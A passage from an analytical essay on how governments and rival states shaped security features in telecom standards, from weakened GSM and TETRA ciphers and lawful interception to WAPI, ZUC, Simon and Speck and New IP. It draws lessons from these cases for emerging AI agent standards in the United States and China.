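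Better evidence comes from the successor cipher, GEA-2, which ETSI defined about a year later. Charles Brookson wrote in 2001 that eased export controls had allowed the improvement. Beierle and colleagues found no planted weakness in GEA-2, although it provides well under 64 bits of security against an attacker who knows enough of the traffic. The designers' experience may have helped, but the export rules had changed in that year and the technology hardly had, so this case comes closer than most to isolating a government's influence on a safety feature.

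Fixing the GEA-1 weakness took more than two decades. Nohl and Luca Melette broke GEA-1 live on stage in 2011, and ETSI prohibited it in phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues then tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including an iPhone XR and a Samsung Galaxy S9, and all six still supported it. That mattered even where no operator used GEA-1, because a fake base station could make a phone switch to it. For more than seven years the ban was binding, but the industry's certification scheme offered no tests to check that GEA-1 was gone. It added them in January 2021, after the researchers had reported the problem.

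### TETRA radios

TETRA is a radio standard for police, armed forces, railways and utilities. ETSI developed it in the 1990s with four ciphers, and governments decided who could use each one. European emergency services got TEA2. WIRED's *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* (2025) reported that emergency services elsewhere could use TEA3 if the European Union considered their country friendly. Police and armies in countries such as Iran could use only TEA1, which was also the cipher for commercial customers.

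TEA1 has an 80-bit key, but its set-up step reduces the key to 32 bits. Crypto Museum traces the design to Philips Crypto, a Dutch company that worked on it for ETSI in 1996 and 1997. One of the developers said the reduction was a condition of export approval and was obvious from the specification.

ETSI, however, showed the specification only to parties that signed a non-disclosure agreement. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the TETRA committee, told the journalist Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the group of cryptographers behind the ciphers had included members of governments. He said that even the TETRA project learned of the shorter key only when it received the ciphers, and that the committee would have preferred the strongest possible key but could not have exported it. An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers knew about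 the shorter key and could have told their customers.

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and made the weakness public in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023). A 2016 graphics card tried every possible key in 52 seconds. Murgatroyd suggested that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, and that computing power had since doubled every 18 months. By that rule, the same search would have taken a comparable machine about six days in 1996. That might have stopped a hobbyist, but an intelligence agency could have bought more machines to search faster.

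Some officials knew about the weakness long before 2023. A leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, cited in Hackaday's *Did TETRA have a backdoor hidden in encrypted police and military radios* (2023), described the encryption in Italian radios for Iran as "less than 40-bits". American companies also bought the same cipher, TEA1. Zetter, in *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*, found it in at least two dozen critical infrastructures in the United States, including electric utilities, an oil refinery and three international airports.

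ETSI (2023) denied that TEA1 had a backdoor, saying that export regulations determine the strength of encryption and that it knew of no attacks on working networks. The researchers replied, in Dark Reading's *TETRA owner dismiss backdoor claims in vulnerability research*, that passive eavesdropping can't be detected. The two sides disagree about the word "backdoor" but agree that the designers shortened the key deliberately.

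Meijer and colleagues alerted the Dutch cybersecurity agency in December 2021, and ETSI released a revised standard in October 2022. Old networks are harder to repair because every radio needs new software or a replacement, and no secure transition is possible while some radios still use the old cipher. The researchers expect these obstacles to rule out migration for many networks.

ETSI recommended end-to-end encryption, an extra layer between the radios, as a remedy. Meijer and colleagues had warned that they could not vouch for such products because the designs were secret and hard to obtain. Two years later the same team examined one, and Bokslag (2025) described an "intentionally weakened" variant that cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

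Governments had strongly recommended that ETSI keep the TETRA ciphers private, and in July 2023 Murgatroyd expected the new ones to stay private too. After criticism from customers, security experts and some of its own members, ETSI (2023) announced in November that its TETRA committee had met, with governments attending, and reached full consensus to publish all the ciphers.

### Lawful interception

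Governments limited the protection encryption gave in the cipher cases, while lawful interception required an added function that lets police or intelligence agencies listen to a particular person's calls, normally under a court order.

Telephone companies had long helped with wiretaps, often because the law required it. Equipment makers built in the necessary features, and some telephone standards bodies wrote them into their standards. The United States has required wiretap access by law since 1994. A common design saved manufacturers from building a different one for each country, and 3GPP continued the practice by including wiretap features in its mobile standards.

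As telephone calls began moving to the internet, participants in an IETF working group on telephone switches asked in 1999 whether to include wiretap features. The IETF's leadership called for a general debate that October, according to ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions between the IETF and* other groups. Nearly 500 people subscribed to a mailing list on the question, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands there, few supported the features, many opposed them and a sizable part of the room abstained.

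In RFC 2804, the policy that followed, the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. It argued that laws differ between countries and that an international body should not design features for each country's laws. It also argued that wiretap functions make a protocol more complex, which tends to create security holes, and that the access point itself needs protection. Its final reason was that a wiretap must stay hidden from the person under surveillance, so a system that allows one cannot guarantee privacy even when nobody is listening.

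The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its participants disagreed and engineers cannot detect the morality of an act "on the wire". It wanted wiretap designs published so that outsiders could review them. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, later published its own design in the IETF's document series and offered wiretapping in its products, although the IETF's standard did not include it. The IETF's leadership added a note to the published design that such designs were specific to one vendor.

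### The argument over access

Police and security services have a serious case for requiring access. If a court can order the search of a house, it should be able to order a wiretap, and the order is useless if the network cannot carry it out. Suspects would move to whichever network police could not tap. A standard interface may also be safer than the improvised ones companies would otherwise build. In its 1999 call for debate, the IETF raised this point and asked whether its engineers could make interception more secure and provide a reliable audit trail. One view at the Washington meeting was that somebody would build wiretaps anyway, so the people who understood the technology should do it. Intelligence services can make a similar case for weak export ciphers, since no court order will make a hostile government hand over its messages.

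RFC 2804 contains much of the case against requiring wiretap access. It argues that somebody will sooner or later exploit any vulnerability in a security system, and that people tend to use effective tools for purposes their designers never intended. It adds that wiretaps work best on suspects who do not expect them, because careful ones can encrypt their own messages.

The Salt Typhoon intrusions tested the first of these claims. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Salt Typhoon, a group investigators link to China, broke into at least nine large American telecoms companies and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump. T-Mobile caught an intrusion early. Its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel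 Chinese hackers* (2026).

Early reports were cautious about whether the hackers had accessed the wiretap systems. Schneier, in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, wrote that they "might have accessed" them, and SecurityWeek, also relying on the Wall Street Journal, called the systems possibly compromised. The headline of Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* is more definite, stating that the FBI revealed a breach of lawful intercept systems. A foreign intelligence service with access to those systems could learn which of its agents the police had found.

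These accounts describe hackers reaching the wiretap systems but do not establish that they got in through them. American networks had many other weaknesses. Gallagher describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by the government's cybersecurity agency, that found "major structural vulnerabilities". The agency withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies and prevent the intrusions. Salt Typhoon therefore supports the IETF's warning that an access point needs strong protection, but removing the access points would not have made the networks safe.

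An agent gateway would need similar protection, because an intruder who broke into it could steal the records of many people's errands at once.

### How far the pattern holds

Together, the cases suggest that states preserve the oversight they want and weaken users' protection from the state. The three ciphers lost very different amounts of strength.

| Cipher | Stated key | Effective key | Reduction in keys to search | Time from design to a remedy |
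|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | 64 bits | 54 bits | About 1,000-fold | About 12 years, until the proposal for A5/3 |
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | About 17 million-fold | 15 years, until ETSI banned it in phones |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | About 280 trillion-fold | About 25 years, until ETSI issued new ciphers |

TETRA is a useful test because a single standard covers both the secrecy of messages and the network's control over its radios. Export rules reduced the secrecy and apparently left the control alone. Murgatroyd describes an identity check, in which the radio and base station prove their identities to each other, and a revocation command, which permanently disables a lost or stolen radio and erases its secret keys. Police forces want both features. Meijer and colleagues found a flaw in the identity check, but it depends on radios producing predictable random numbers, and nothing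 suggests that a government asked for it.

States also backed strong encryption in some cases. West Germany fought for a longer GSM key, and European governments gave their own police TEA2, in which the researchers found no comparable weakness. States seem to want strong encryption for themselves and for anyone whose calls a rival might overhear, but to accept weak encryption for foreigners and ordinary customers, who had little say in these committees. The choice of standards body also mattered. Telephone bodies, whose members were legally required to help the police, included interception in their standards, while the IETF left it out.

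If agent standards follow the same pattern, governments will support identity, logging and revocation, but the limits on what the holder of the logs can see and how widely a revocation order can apply will be weak. The telecom cases are of little use for predicting how governments will treat human approval, because none of them involved a comparable feature.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they became known only when ciphers failed, engineers talked or hackers got in. The sample would miss a committee that quietly resisted pressure, or a weakness that nobody has found. Ciphers that state agencies designed openly for international use, such as China's ZUC and the American Simon and Speck, have separate histories.

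Rivalry was not always the main cause. Britain and West Germany were allies when they argued over A5/1 in the GSM talks, and the threat from East Germany was a reason to make the encryption stronger. TEA1 comes closest to a product of rivalry, because its export rules separated friendly countries from unfriendly ones. But Murgatroyd linked its limits to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of states coordinate their export controls, so the weakness also came partly from cooperation between governments.

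## Cases of rival national standards, from Wi-Fi to 5G

Rivalry was more open in five later disputes. In four of them, Chinese and Western companies or governments clashed over Wi-Fi security, 4G encryption, 5G error correction and a redesign of the internet protocol. In the fifth, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to get two of its own ciphers into international standards. Each dispute has two outcomes, one for the proposal and one for the security feature, because a country can lose without any user losing protection, or win with a weak design.

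### WAPI against 802.11i

The first Wi-Fi networks used an encryption scheme called WEP, which China had good reason to distrust. WEP relied on RC4, a cipher that stretches a key into a long run of random-looking bits called a keystream. The sender combines the keystream with the message, and the receiver, who has the same key, removes it. This is safe only if no two messages share a keystream. If two do, an eavesdropper can combine the scrambled messages to cancel the keystream, then often work out both plain messages with some guesswork. To prevent this, WEP added a new number to the key for every packet, but the number had only 24 bits, so a busy network could use all 17 million values within hours and start repeating them. In 2001 cryptographers also showed that some of these numbers revealed parts of the key, and free programs were soon recovering whole keys from recorded traffic.

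Two groups worked on replacements for WEP. The IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards (known as 802.11), prepared an amendment called 802.11i. It used AES, a Belgian cipher that NIST had chosen after an open international competition. A Chinese industry group developed WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). Under WAPI, a separate server checks certificates from both the laptop and the wireless access point, so the laptop can recognise a fake access point. WEP had no such check. But China classified WAPI's cipher, so outsiders could not tell how well it protected messages.

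In May 2003 China issued standards that made WAPI compulsory from December, according to a timeline by ANSI, the American standards institute. China later postponed the date to June 2004. Cromer explains in *China's WAPI Policy* that foreign firms could get the technology only by negotiating a licence with one of about two dozen Chinese companies chosen by the government, which might be their competitors. In the WTO's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), American officials complained that these terms had in effect forced foreign makers to share technical secrets with those competitors.

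eWeek reported China's stated reason, that the security of 802.11 threatened its national security. Cromer suggests that a country bringing a trade complaint could have replied that the rest of the world considered Wi-Fi secure enough. That reply would have been weak in 2003, when the flaws in WEP were public. It became much stronger in June 2004, when the IEEE approved 802.11i.

By then China had already suspended the mandate indefinitely, in April 2004. Intel had announced in March that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China, and Broadcom had made a similar decision. The US trade representative and the secretaries of state and commerce had also sent a joint letter of protest. According to Cromer, their main concern in the letter was technology transfer. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either government wanted weaker encryption.

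China then asked ISO to adopt WAPI. ISO approval would have made a WAPI mandate easier to defend under trade law, because members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

Voting on WAPI and 802.11i closed on 7 March 2006. IT World Canada reported that WAPI lost by 17 votes to 8, while 802.11i won by 24 to 3. InformationWeek reported 22 per cent support for WAPI, which does not match those counts, but both results were well below the two-thirds it needed. Secrecy was a major objection. An IEEE document cited concerns about the undisclosed algorithm and added that WAPI's supporters had declined to give working devices to non-Chinese companies.

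WAPI's developers blamed Intel and the IEEE for its defeat at ISO and asked ISO to investigate, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. Americans do dominate the IEEE, and made up 67 per cent of its standards board according to 2021 Atlantic Council data. But national bodies cast the votes at ISO, and only eight of them backed WAPI.

China did publish the cipher, SMS4, as Johnston (2006) pointed out on a cryptography mailing list eight days after the vote closed. In 2021 ISO added the cipher, by then called SM4, to its general standard for block ciphers. Secrecy had probably been a real obstacle and not just a pretext, although much else changed in those 15 years.

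In 2008 China asked ISO to make WAPI a separate standard, an attempt that also failed. The China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) responds to four objections from the IEEE: that only the IEEE had the experience to revise Wi-Fi standards, that WAPI would be orphaned as Wi-Fi developed, that part of it fell outside the committee's scope, and that it might infringe IEEE copyright. None of these objections was about how well WAPI protected users. China said 802.11i had "security loopholes and structural weaknesses" but didn't name any. By then both sides were arguing mostly about who controlled Wi-Fi standards.

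Meanwhile, the mandate had returned for phones. Until 2009, Chinese regulators did not approve any phone that could use Wi-Fi, so foreign makers had to disable it. The ministry responsible then began approving such phones, but only if they also supported WAPI. Its officials told the Americans that no written rule existed. CIO reported that Apple, which had removed Wi-Fi from the iPhones it sold in China, added WAPI to a new model in 2010.

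Phones for the Chinese market therefore ended up with both systems. Elsewhere, the industry's certification programme required AES encryption in new Wi-Fi products from 2006. The standard split, but nobody has shown that the dispute left users on either side with weaker encryption. Buyers of foreign phones in China went without Wi-Fi on them for several years.

### ZUC in 4G

The 4G standard, LTE, already had two sets of security algorithms when China asked for its own. One used AES and the other used SNOW 3G, a cipher of European origin. Each set had one algorithm for encryption and another for detecting tampered messages. In May 2009, 3GPP's security group agreed to add a third set from China. ETSI/SAGE's *Specification of the 3GPP Confidentiality and Integrity Algorithms 128-EEA3 & 128-EIA3* (2011) explains that the algorithms had to be Chinese for the Chinese authorities to permit their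 use. Experts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed them around a new cipher, ZUC.

SAGE, ETSI's group of cryptographers, had designed GEA-1 in secret. This time its task force examined the cipher, paid two academic teams to do the same and then opened it to the public. The task force would pass the cipher only if it had no practical attack against it, a high security margin and a clear reason for every component.

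Researchers found serious problems during the public phase. ZUC begins by loading its registers with the key and a public value that changes from message to message, then mixes them for 32 rounds. Different public values have to produce different keystreams, or the problem that ruined WEP returns. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Attacks Against Stream Cipher ZUC*, explain how the June 2010 version could fail. One step compared two 31-bit numbers bit by bit, writing a 0 where they matched and a 1 where they differed. The registers, however, treated 31 ones as the same number as 31 zeros. If one public value led to all ones and another to all zeros, the difference between them vanished and the cipher produced identical keystreams.

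Wu and colleagues turned this into two attacks. About one key in 43,000 was vulnerable to the first, and an attacker could identify such a key with roughly 10,000 pairs of public values. Recovering the whole key then took about 2⁹⁹ steps, which is far too many to be practical but well below the 2¹²⁸ expected for a key of that length. The second attack worked on every key. The attacker needed about 2⁵⁴ public values to find a matching pair, and then only 2⁶⁷ steps to recover the key. In LTE those values have only 38 bits, so no single key would ever be used with that many.

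Other researchers found a separate way in which the start-up procedure lost part of the key's randomness, and a third team found how to forge messages. The designers had introduced one of these flaws between January and June 2010, after the paid teams had started work, in a change meant to block an attack that a student was investigating. That attack turned out to rest on a false assumption. The step that Wu and colleagues exploited was already in the version that both paid teams examined.

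In January 2011 the designers reversed the harmful change and replaced the faulty step with one that kept different values distinct. SAGE asked for about six more months of public review, which found no significant problems, and then told 3GPP that it could adopt the algorithms. The flawed version had been public for about seven months, and no manufacturer had built it into a phone.

SAGE's one remaining reservation was that ZUC resembled SNOW 3G in some respects. It had wanted the third set to differ enough from the others that one discovery would not break two of them. SAGE accepted the resemblance because the third set was meant to satisfy China, and two dissimilar ciphers were already available.

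China's government then tried to guarantee ZUC a domestic market. According to ECIPE, a European trade think tank, officials indicated in early 2012 that 4G equipment in China could use only domestic encryption algorithms. The United States objected, and in the USTR's *23rd U.S.-China Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade* (2012) China agreed not to mandate any particular encryption standard for commercial 4G equipment. American officials estimated that the market at stake was worth $30 billion. In the Chinese version, which appears in the US-China Business Council's *China's List of Outcomes*, the government also promised to listen to comments while studying how to implement ZUC, so it had evidently not given up on the cipher. ECIPE still describes ZUC as a requirement in practice.

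3GPP's rules require 4G phones to support the SNOW 3G and AES ciphers, while support for ZUC is optional. Operators decide whether to encrypt users' data, whichever ciphers a phone supports, and adding ZUC did not change that.

A 3GPP draft from 2026 covers a version of the ZUC cipher with a 256-bit key. Cryptographers have published attacks on 31 of that version's 33 start-up rounds, although the attacks assume weak keys with a known relation between them.

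### Simon and Speck

The NSA had damaged its credibility with standards bodies through Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. Such generators produce the unpredictable numbers from which other software makes its keys. This one used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, which the NSA had supplied. From a secret internal number s, it calculated the point sQ, most of which it released as output, and the point sP, from which it took its next secret. Anyone who knew a number e for which P = eQ could multiply the output point by e:

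e × sQ = s × eQ = sP

They would then have the next secret and could predict all of the generator's later output. This required knowing e, so only whoever had chosen the points could exploit the weakness.

In *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, Ashur and Luykx write that ISO standardised this generator in November 2005, before NIST did. They quote the NSA's description of the effort as "a challenge in finesse". Cryptographers were already suspicious, and their suspicion became a scandal in 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents.

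In the summer of 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for cheap devices with little computing power. The American national body proposed them for an ISO standard on lightweight encryption in autumn 2014. The NSA had released them without a security analysis or an explanation of its design choices, which ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* calls a breach of normal practice. The designers issued notes on both subjects only in 2017. Tech Monitor reported claims that the agency refused to answer questions about part of how Simon expands its key.

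The NSA stated that it knew of no way for anyone, including itself, to exploit the ciphers. It had also certified the strongest versions for American national security systems. The certification is a good argument against an ordinary weakness, because an enemy could find one and read American secrets. It is less reassuring about a weakness like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, because exploiting that kind requires a secret number that only the designer has.

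The NSA's defenders thought it was enough that academic cryptographers had been studying the ciphers for several years. Their opponents also wanted a full explanation of why the ciphers were designed as they were, since an agency with a large staff of cryptographers may know attacks that the public does not. SAGE had required the same explanation from ZUC's designers, and they had provided it. Ashur, who represented Belgium, said after the vote that the Russians and Chinese were much more cooperative in addressing such concerns.

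In 2017 the NSA withdrew the smaller and weaker versions to win support, but in April 2018 the committee rejected the rest after three and a half years of discussion. Some of the strongest resistance came from American allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel. Distrust of the NSA explains the rejection better than rivalry between blocs does.

After the decision, small devices could still use two other ciphers in the lightweight standard, PRESENT from the French company Orange and CLEFIA from Sony. The decision may still have delayed some users. Google had planned to use Speck on cheap Android phones that were too slow for AES, but it dropped the plan in 2018 amid the criticism and released an alternative in early 2019.

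In November 2018, seven months after rejecting Simon and Speck, ISO published specifications for using the ciphers in radio-frequency tags, the small chips that identify goods in warehouses, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different committee handles those tags. Their acceptance there fits Lerner and Tirole's account of sponsors who look for a friendlier forum, although the two committees were also considering different products.

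### Polar codes against LDPC codes

The best-known dispute over 5G was about error correction. Radio signals pick up noise, so a transmitter adds extra bits that the receiver can use to reconstruct damaged ones. The American engineer Robert Gallager devised one family of error-correcting codes, LDPC, in the early 1960s. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published another, polar codes, in 2009. Huawei invested heavily in polar codes and promoted them at 3GPP with the support of other Chinese companies. Qualcomm, Samsung and others favoured LDPC. Patent royalties and national prestige depended on the choice.

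In late 2016 3GPP chose LDPC codes to carry users' data and polar codes to carry the control messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit. Every 5G phone uses both codes, so the agreement did not create incompatible products, as compromises can when they put two competing options into a standard and let each maker choose.

The decision still stirred national feeling in 2018, when Chinese internet users accused the computer maker Lenovo of disloyalty for having supported LDPC in an earlier round. Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company, and Huawei thanked Lenovo for its later support of polar codes. A company that had faced such a campaign might well vote with other companies from its country next time.

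The dispute did not affect 5G's encryption. A phone encrypts its data before adding the extra bits, and the receiver corrects errors before decrypting, so either code works on encrypted data. A different 3GPP group writes the security rules, and it carried over the three families of algorithms from 4G, including ZUC. The lowest-level control messages, which use polar codes, are unencrypted, as they were in 4G. The case is evidence that rivals can divide a standard between them, but it is little evidence of how they treat safety features, because the dispute did not involve one.

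### New IP at the ITU

The dispute over New IP is closer to those that might arise over agents, because the proposal included ways to identify senders and stop their traffic. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese state-owned operators and China's industry ministry presented the idea at the ITU. They argued that the existing internet protocol could not guarantee the speed and reliability that holographic calls or remote surgery would require. They also wanted a design with built-in security that could connect very different networks, such as those of satellites and factory machines.

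One proposed security function would let the network stop traffic from a given address. Huawei's engineers intended it for denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of hijacked machines flood a website with requests. Today the victim usually has to absorb or filter the flood, whereas a shut-off message could halt it near its source. The idea was not specifically Chinese, since a group of mainly American academics had proposed something similar in 2008, in which the sender's network card would block traffic at the victim's request.

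The function's potential for abuse depends on who controls it. Letting a victim stop only the traffic sent to it resembles blocking a caller, but if a network operator can stop all traffic from an address, a government can order the operator to silence a person. Critics feared the second arrangement, particularly because the network must know who a sender is to stop them reliably. They called the function a "shut up command" when the proposal was widely covered in the press in March 2020.

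The IETF objected on other grounds. It saw no evidence that engineers could not extend the existing protocols to meet the new needs, and it warned that a separate design would duplicate its work and make networks less compatible. Several Western governments and the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe also opposed the plan.

Huawei replied that New IP was technical research, open to engineers everywhere, and gave no government control over the internet. No complete specification existed, so no one could check the critics' fears or Huawei's assurances. A detailed draft that gave the victim control of the shut-off function might have answered some of the critics, but it would not have satisfied the IETF.

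Despite China's strength at the ITU, the telecommunication study groups did not agree to take New IP up, and it had stalled under that name by the end of 2020. The Atlantic Council found in 2021 that Chinese experts held 28 per cent of the posts that direct technical questions in these groups, while Americans held 4 per cent. Some of New IP's ideas came back later under other labels. The shut-off function, a possible defence against flooding attacks, disappeared from the debate with the rest of the plan before anyone had tested it separately.

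### Why some features survived

Open review was ZUC's main protection. Cryptographers could find its flaws because they had the design, and 3GPP could wait for repairs because its members had agreed on the stages in advance. Secrecy hurt WAPI in the ISO vote. Simon and Speck had public designs, but they were hurt by explanations that came late and didn't satisfy critics. Reviewers need both the design and the reasons for it. Review also gives a suspicious government better evidence than the designer's nationality, which may be why Western experts accepted a cipher from a Chinese state academy.

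LTE's modular design made it possible to accept ZUC without giving anything up. A phone tells the network which algorithms it supports, and the network picks one, so a new cipher can be added alongside the old ones. Supporting several ciphers can be risky. GSM phones could use the same key with the weak export cipher and the stronger A5/1, so the export cipher exposed traffic encrypted with A5/1. LTE prevents this by deriving a different key for each algorithm. The network also repeats the phone's list back to it in a message protected against tampering, so an attacker cannot remove the strong ciphers from the list undetected.

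Manufacturers then had a reason to support both Chinese and international standards. They wanted to sell nearly the same phone in China and elsewhere, and adding a cipher cost less than losing either market. Chinese makers had the same reason to keep AES and ordinary Wi-Fi. Manufacturers supported WAPI for this reason even after ISO had rejected it. The incentive would be weaker for companies that sell in only one bloc, or for a feature that costs much more than a few thousand transistors on a chip.

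An agent could similarly carry two identities, a signature tied to a web domain and a number from a Chinese registry, and show whichever the other side accepts. But the registry could still delete the agent, a power that a cipher's designer normally lacks. Adding the registry as a module makes the formats compatible but doesn't settle who may delete an agent, or whether a deletion in one country should count in another.

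### The contests as a base rate

| Contest | Main rivals | Security feature | Fate of the proposal | Fate of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI, 2003–2010 | China; the IEEE, Intel and the US government | Encryption and identity checks on Wi-Fi | ISO refused it, but phones for China had to support it | Split, with no known loss of strength |
| ZUC, 2009–2012 | China; the United States, over the mandate | Encryption and tamper detection in 4G | 3GPP adopted it as a third set | Optional, as before, at full strength after repair |
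| Simon and Speck, 2014–2018 | The NSA; delegates from several US allies | Encryption for small devices | ISO refused it in one standard and accepted it in another | Optional, with other ciphers available |
| Polar and LDPC codes, 2016 | Huawei and its supporters; Qualcomm, Samsung and others | None | 3GPP gave each code its own channels | Not affected |
| New IP, 2019–2020 | Huawei and Chinese state bodies; the IETF and Western governments | Sender identity and a traffic shut-off | The ITU did not adopt it | Left out |

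Four of these contests involved a security feature, and no one has shown that the rivalry weakened it in any of them. Four is a small sample. Even if half of all such contests weakened the feature, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of seeing no weakening in four contests. The four are also not independent, because China entered the ZUC talks with its experience of WAPI, and the same two governments bargained over both mandates.

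These cases are also famous, and less well-known ones may have gone differently. For *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) read submissions from 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, that NIST had asked about Chinese behaviour in standards bodies. One described a case of undue influence, and two more asserted that the problem existed. American standards professionals gave a similar picture in conversations, and Sheehan and Feldgoise tentatively concluded that manipulation was rare and mostly failed. They also mention a report that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had received orders to vote for Huawei's proposal.

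Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that the organisations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. A larger problem is that NIST asked about manipulation and unfair advantage, but delegates can agree on a weak feature without breaking any rules, as they apparently did with A5/1.

Including older contests would add little information. The Atlantic Council describes France's long campaign for its colour television system, SECAM, which most of Europe rejected in favour of a West German system that was easier to edit. The case supports the view that state backing alone cannot make a standard succeed, but no comparable safety feature was at stake in colour television.

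Later discoveries could also change the results. Outsiders took more than 20 years to expose the weaknesses in GEA-1 and TEA1, and ZUC has been in the 4G standard for about 15. ZUC's public design makes a hidden weakness less likely, but fewer people have examined Wi-Fi products with WAPI and tags with Simon or Speck.

Most of the features in the table are also a poor basis for forecasts about agents. A rival can accept a sound cipher once reviewers are satisfied, but review cannot remove the control that comes with a shut-off function or an identity registry. Of the five contests, only New IP centered on such control, and none involved human approval or limits on what a program may do. The record gives some grounds for optimism about encryption and signatures in agent protocols, but the only precedent for revocation and state-run identity is New IP, where the feature was lost.

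## What governments and analysts say about agent standards

Governments have announced their aims for agent standards before most of the bargaining has taken place. These announcements are evidence of what officials want, or want others to think they want, but not of what a standard will contain. In the Wi-Fi dispute, China said it made WAPI compulsory for national security, while American officials saw the requirement as a way for China to obtain foreign technology, and both accounts may have been right.

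### The United States

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells the State and Commerce departments to use the country's position in standards bodies to favour innovation and American values and to oppose authoritarian influence. The emphasis had changed quickly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recounts that an order from the previous administration had asked NIST for guidelines on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and that President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

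NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, with three "pillars". The first is to help industry write agent standards and to support American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is to foster open-source protocols maintained by their own communities, and the third is research on agent security and identity. NIST justifies the security work on commercial grounds, warning that if people do not trust agents, the result may be "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". This is a good reason to build features that buyers want, such as protection against stolen tokens, but a company has less reason to pay for logs that would help a stranger harmed by its agent.

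Three days after the launch, American officials presented the initiative at a summit in India, on a panel with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Nobody on the panel represented a Chinese company or a consumer group. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Sihao Huang compared agent protocols to internet protocols. Huang said that closed networks tied to particular nations had failed to spread, while open protocols had benefited the whole world and made Silicon Valley rich. The acting head of NIST's AI centre promised voluntary standards, and said that brake lights are red because the industry agreed on the colour, not because a government ordered it. But American safety regulations do require red brake lights, so the example better supports voluntary standards backed by law.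 The four companies agreed that open protocols prevent customers from getting stuck with one supplier.

By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence"; Dinner (2026) covers the order's effects at NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre is therefore meant to resist foreign scrutiny of American AI while it checks rivals' systems for backdoors.

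NIST's technical work has been much less political. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk by a NIST identity specialist.

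NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, draws on those responses. It argues that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it, because an agent that uses its user's password leaves no record of which of them acted. It also recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. Most of the tools it suggests already exist. The post raises the same concern about prompt fatigue, and one remedy it mentions is an approved "flight plan", in which the user agrees to a set of actions in advance. It does not mention China or American leadership.

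A second post on identity, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. In the same month, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, including limiting agents' access, routing their network traffic through a monitored gateway and being able to shut them down quickly. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, but no standard for an agent protocol.

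NIST has also postponed the part of the identity problem that rivalry affects most. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that NIST's project does not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may. An American company would probably treat an unfamiliar agent from a Chinese ticket seller as one of these.

The centre's independence is now also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list includes a draft open for comment until February 2027, so publication either resumed or never stopped completely. Closer White House control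 could still make it harder for other countries to accept the centre as a neutral source of safety advice.

### China

On 8 May 2026 the Chinese agencies for cyberspace, economic planning and industry issued their Implementation Opinions on AI agents. In the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the agencies call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make by itself. For the traveller who wants a flight to New York, the agent might be allowed to compare fares by itself but need authorisation to pay for the ticket. Accepting an airline's offer to settle a legal claim might be left to the traveller alone. The agencies have not yet sorted such cases, but they want users to keep the right to know what an agent is doing and the final say over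 its autonomous actions.

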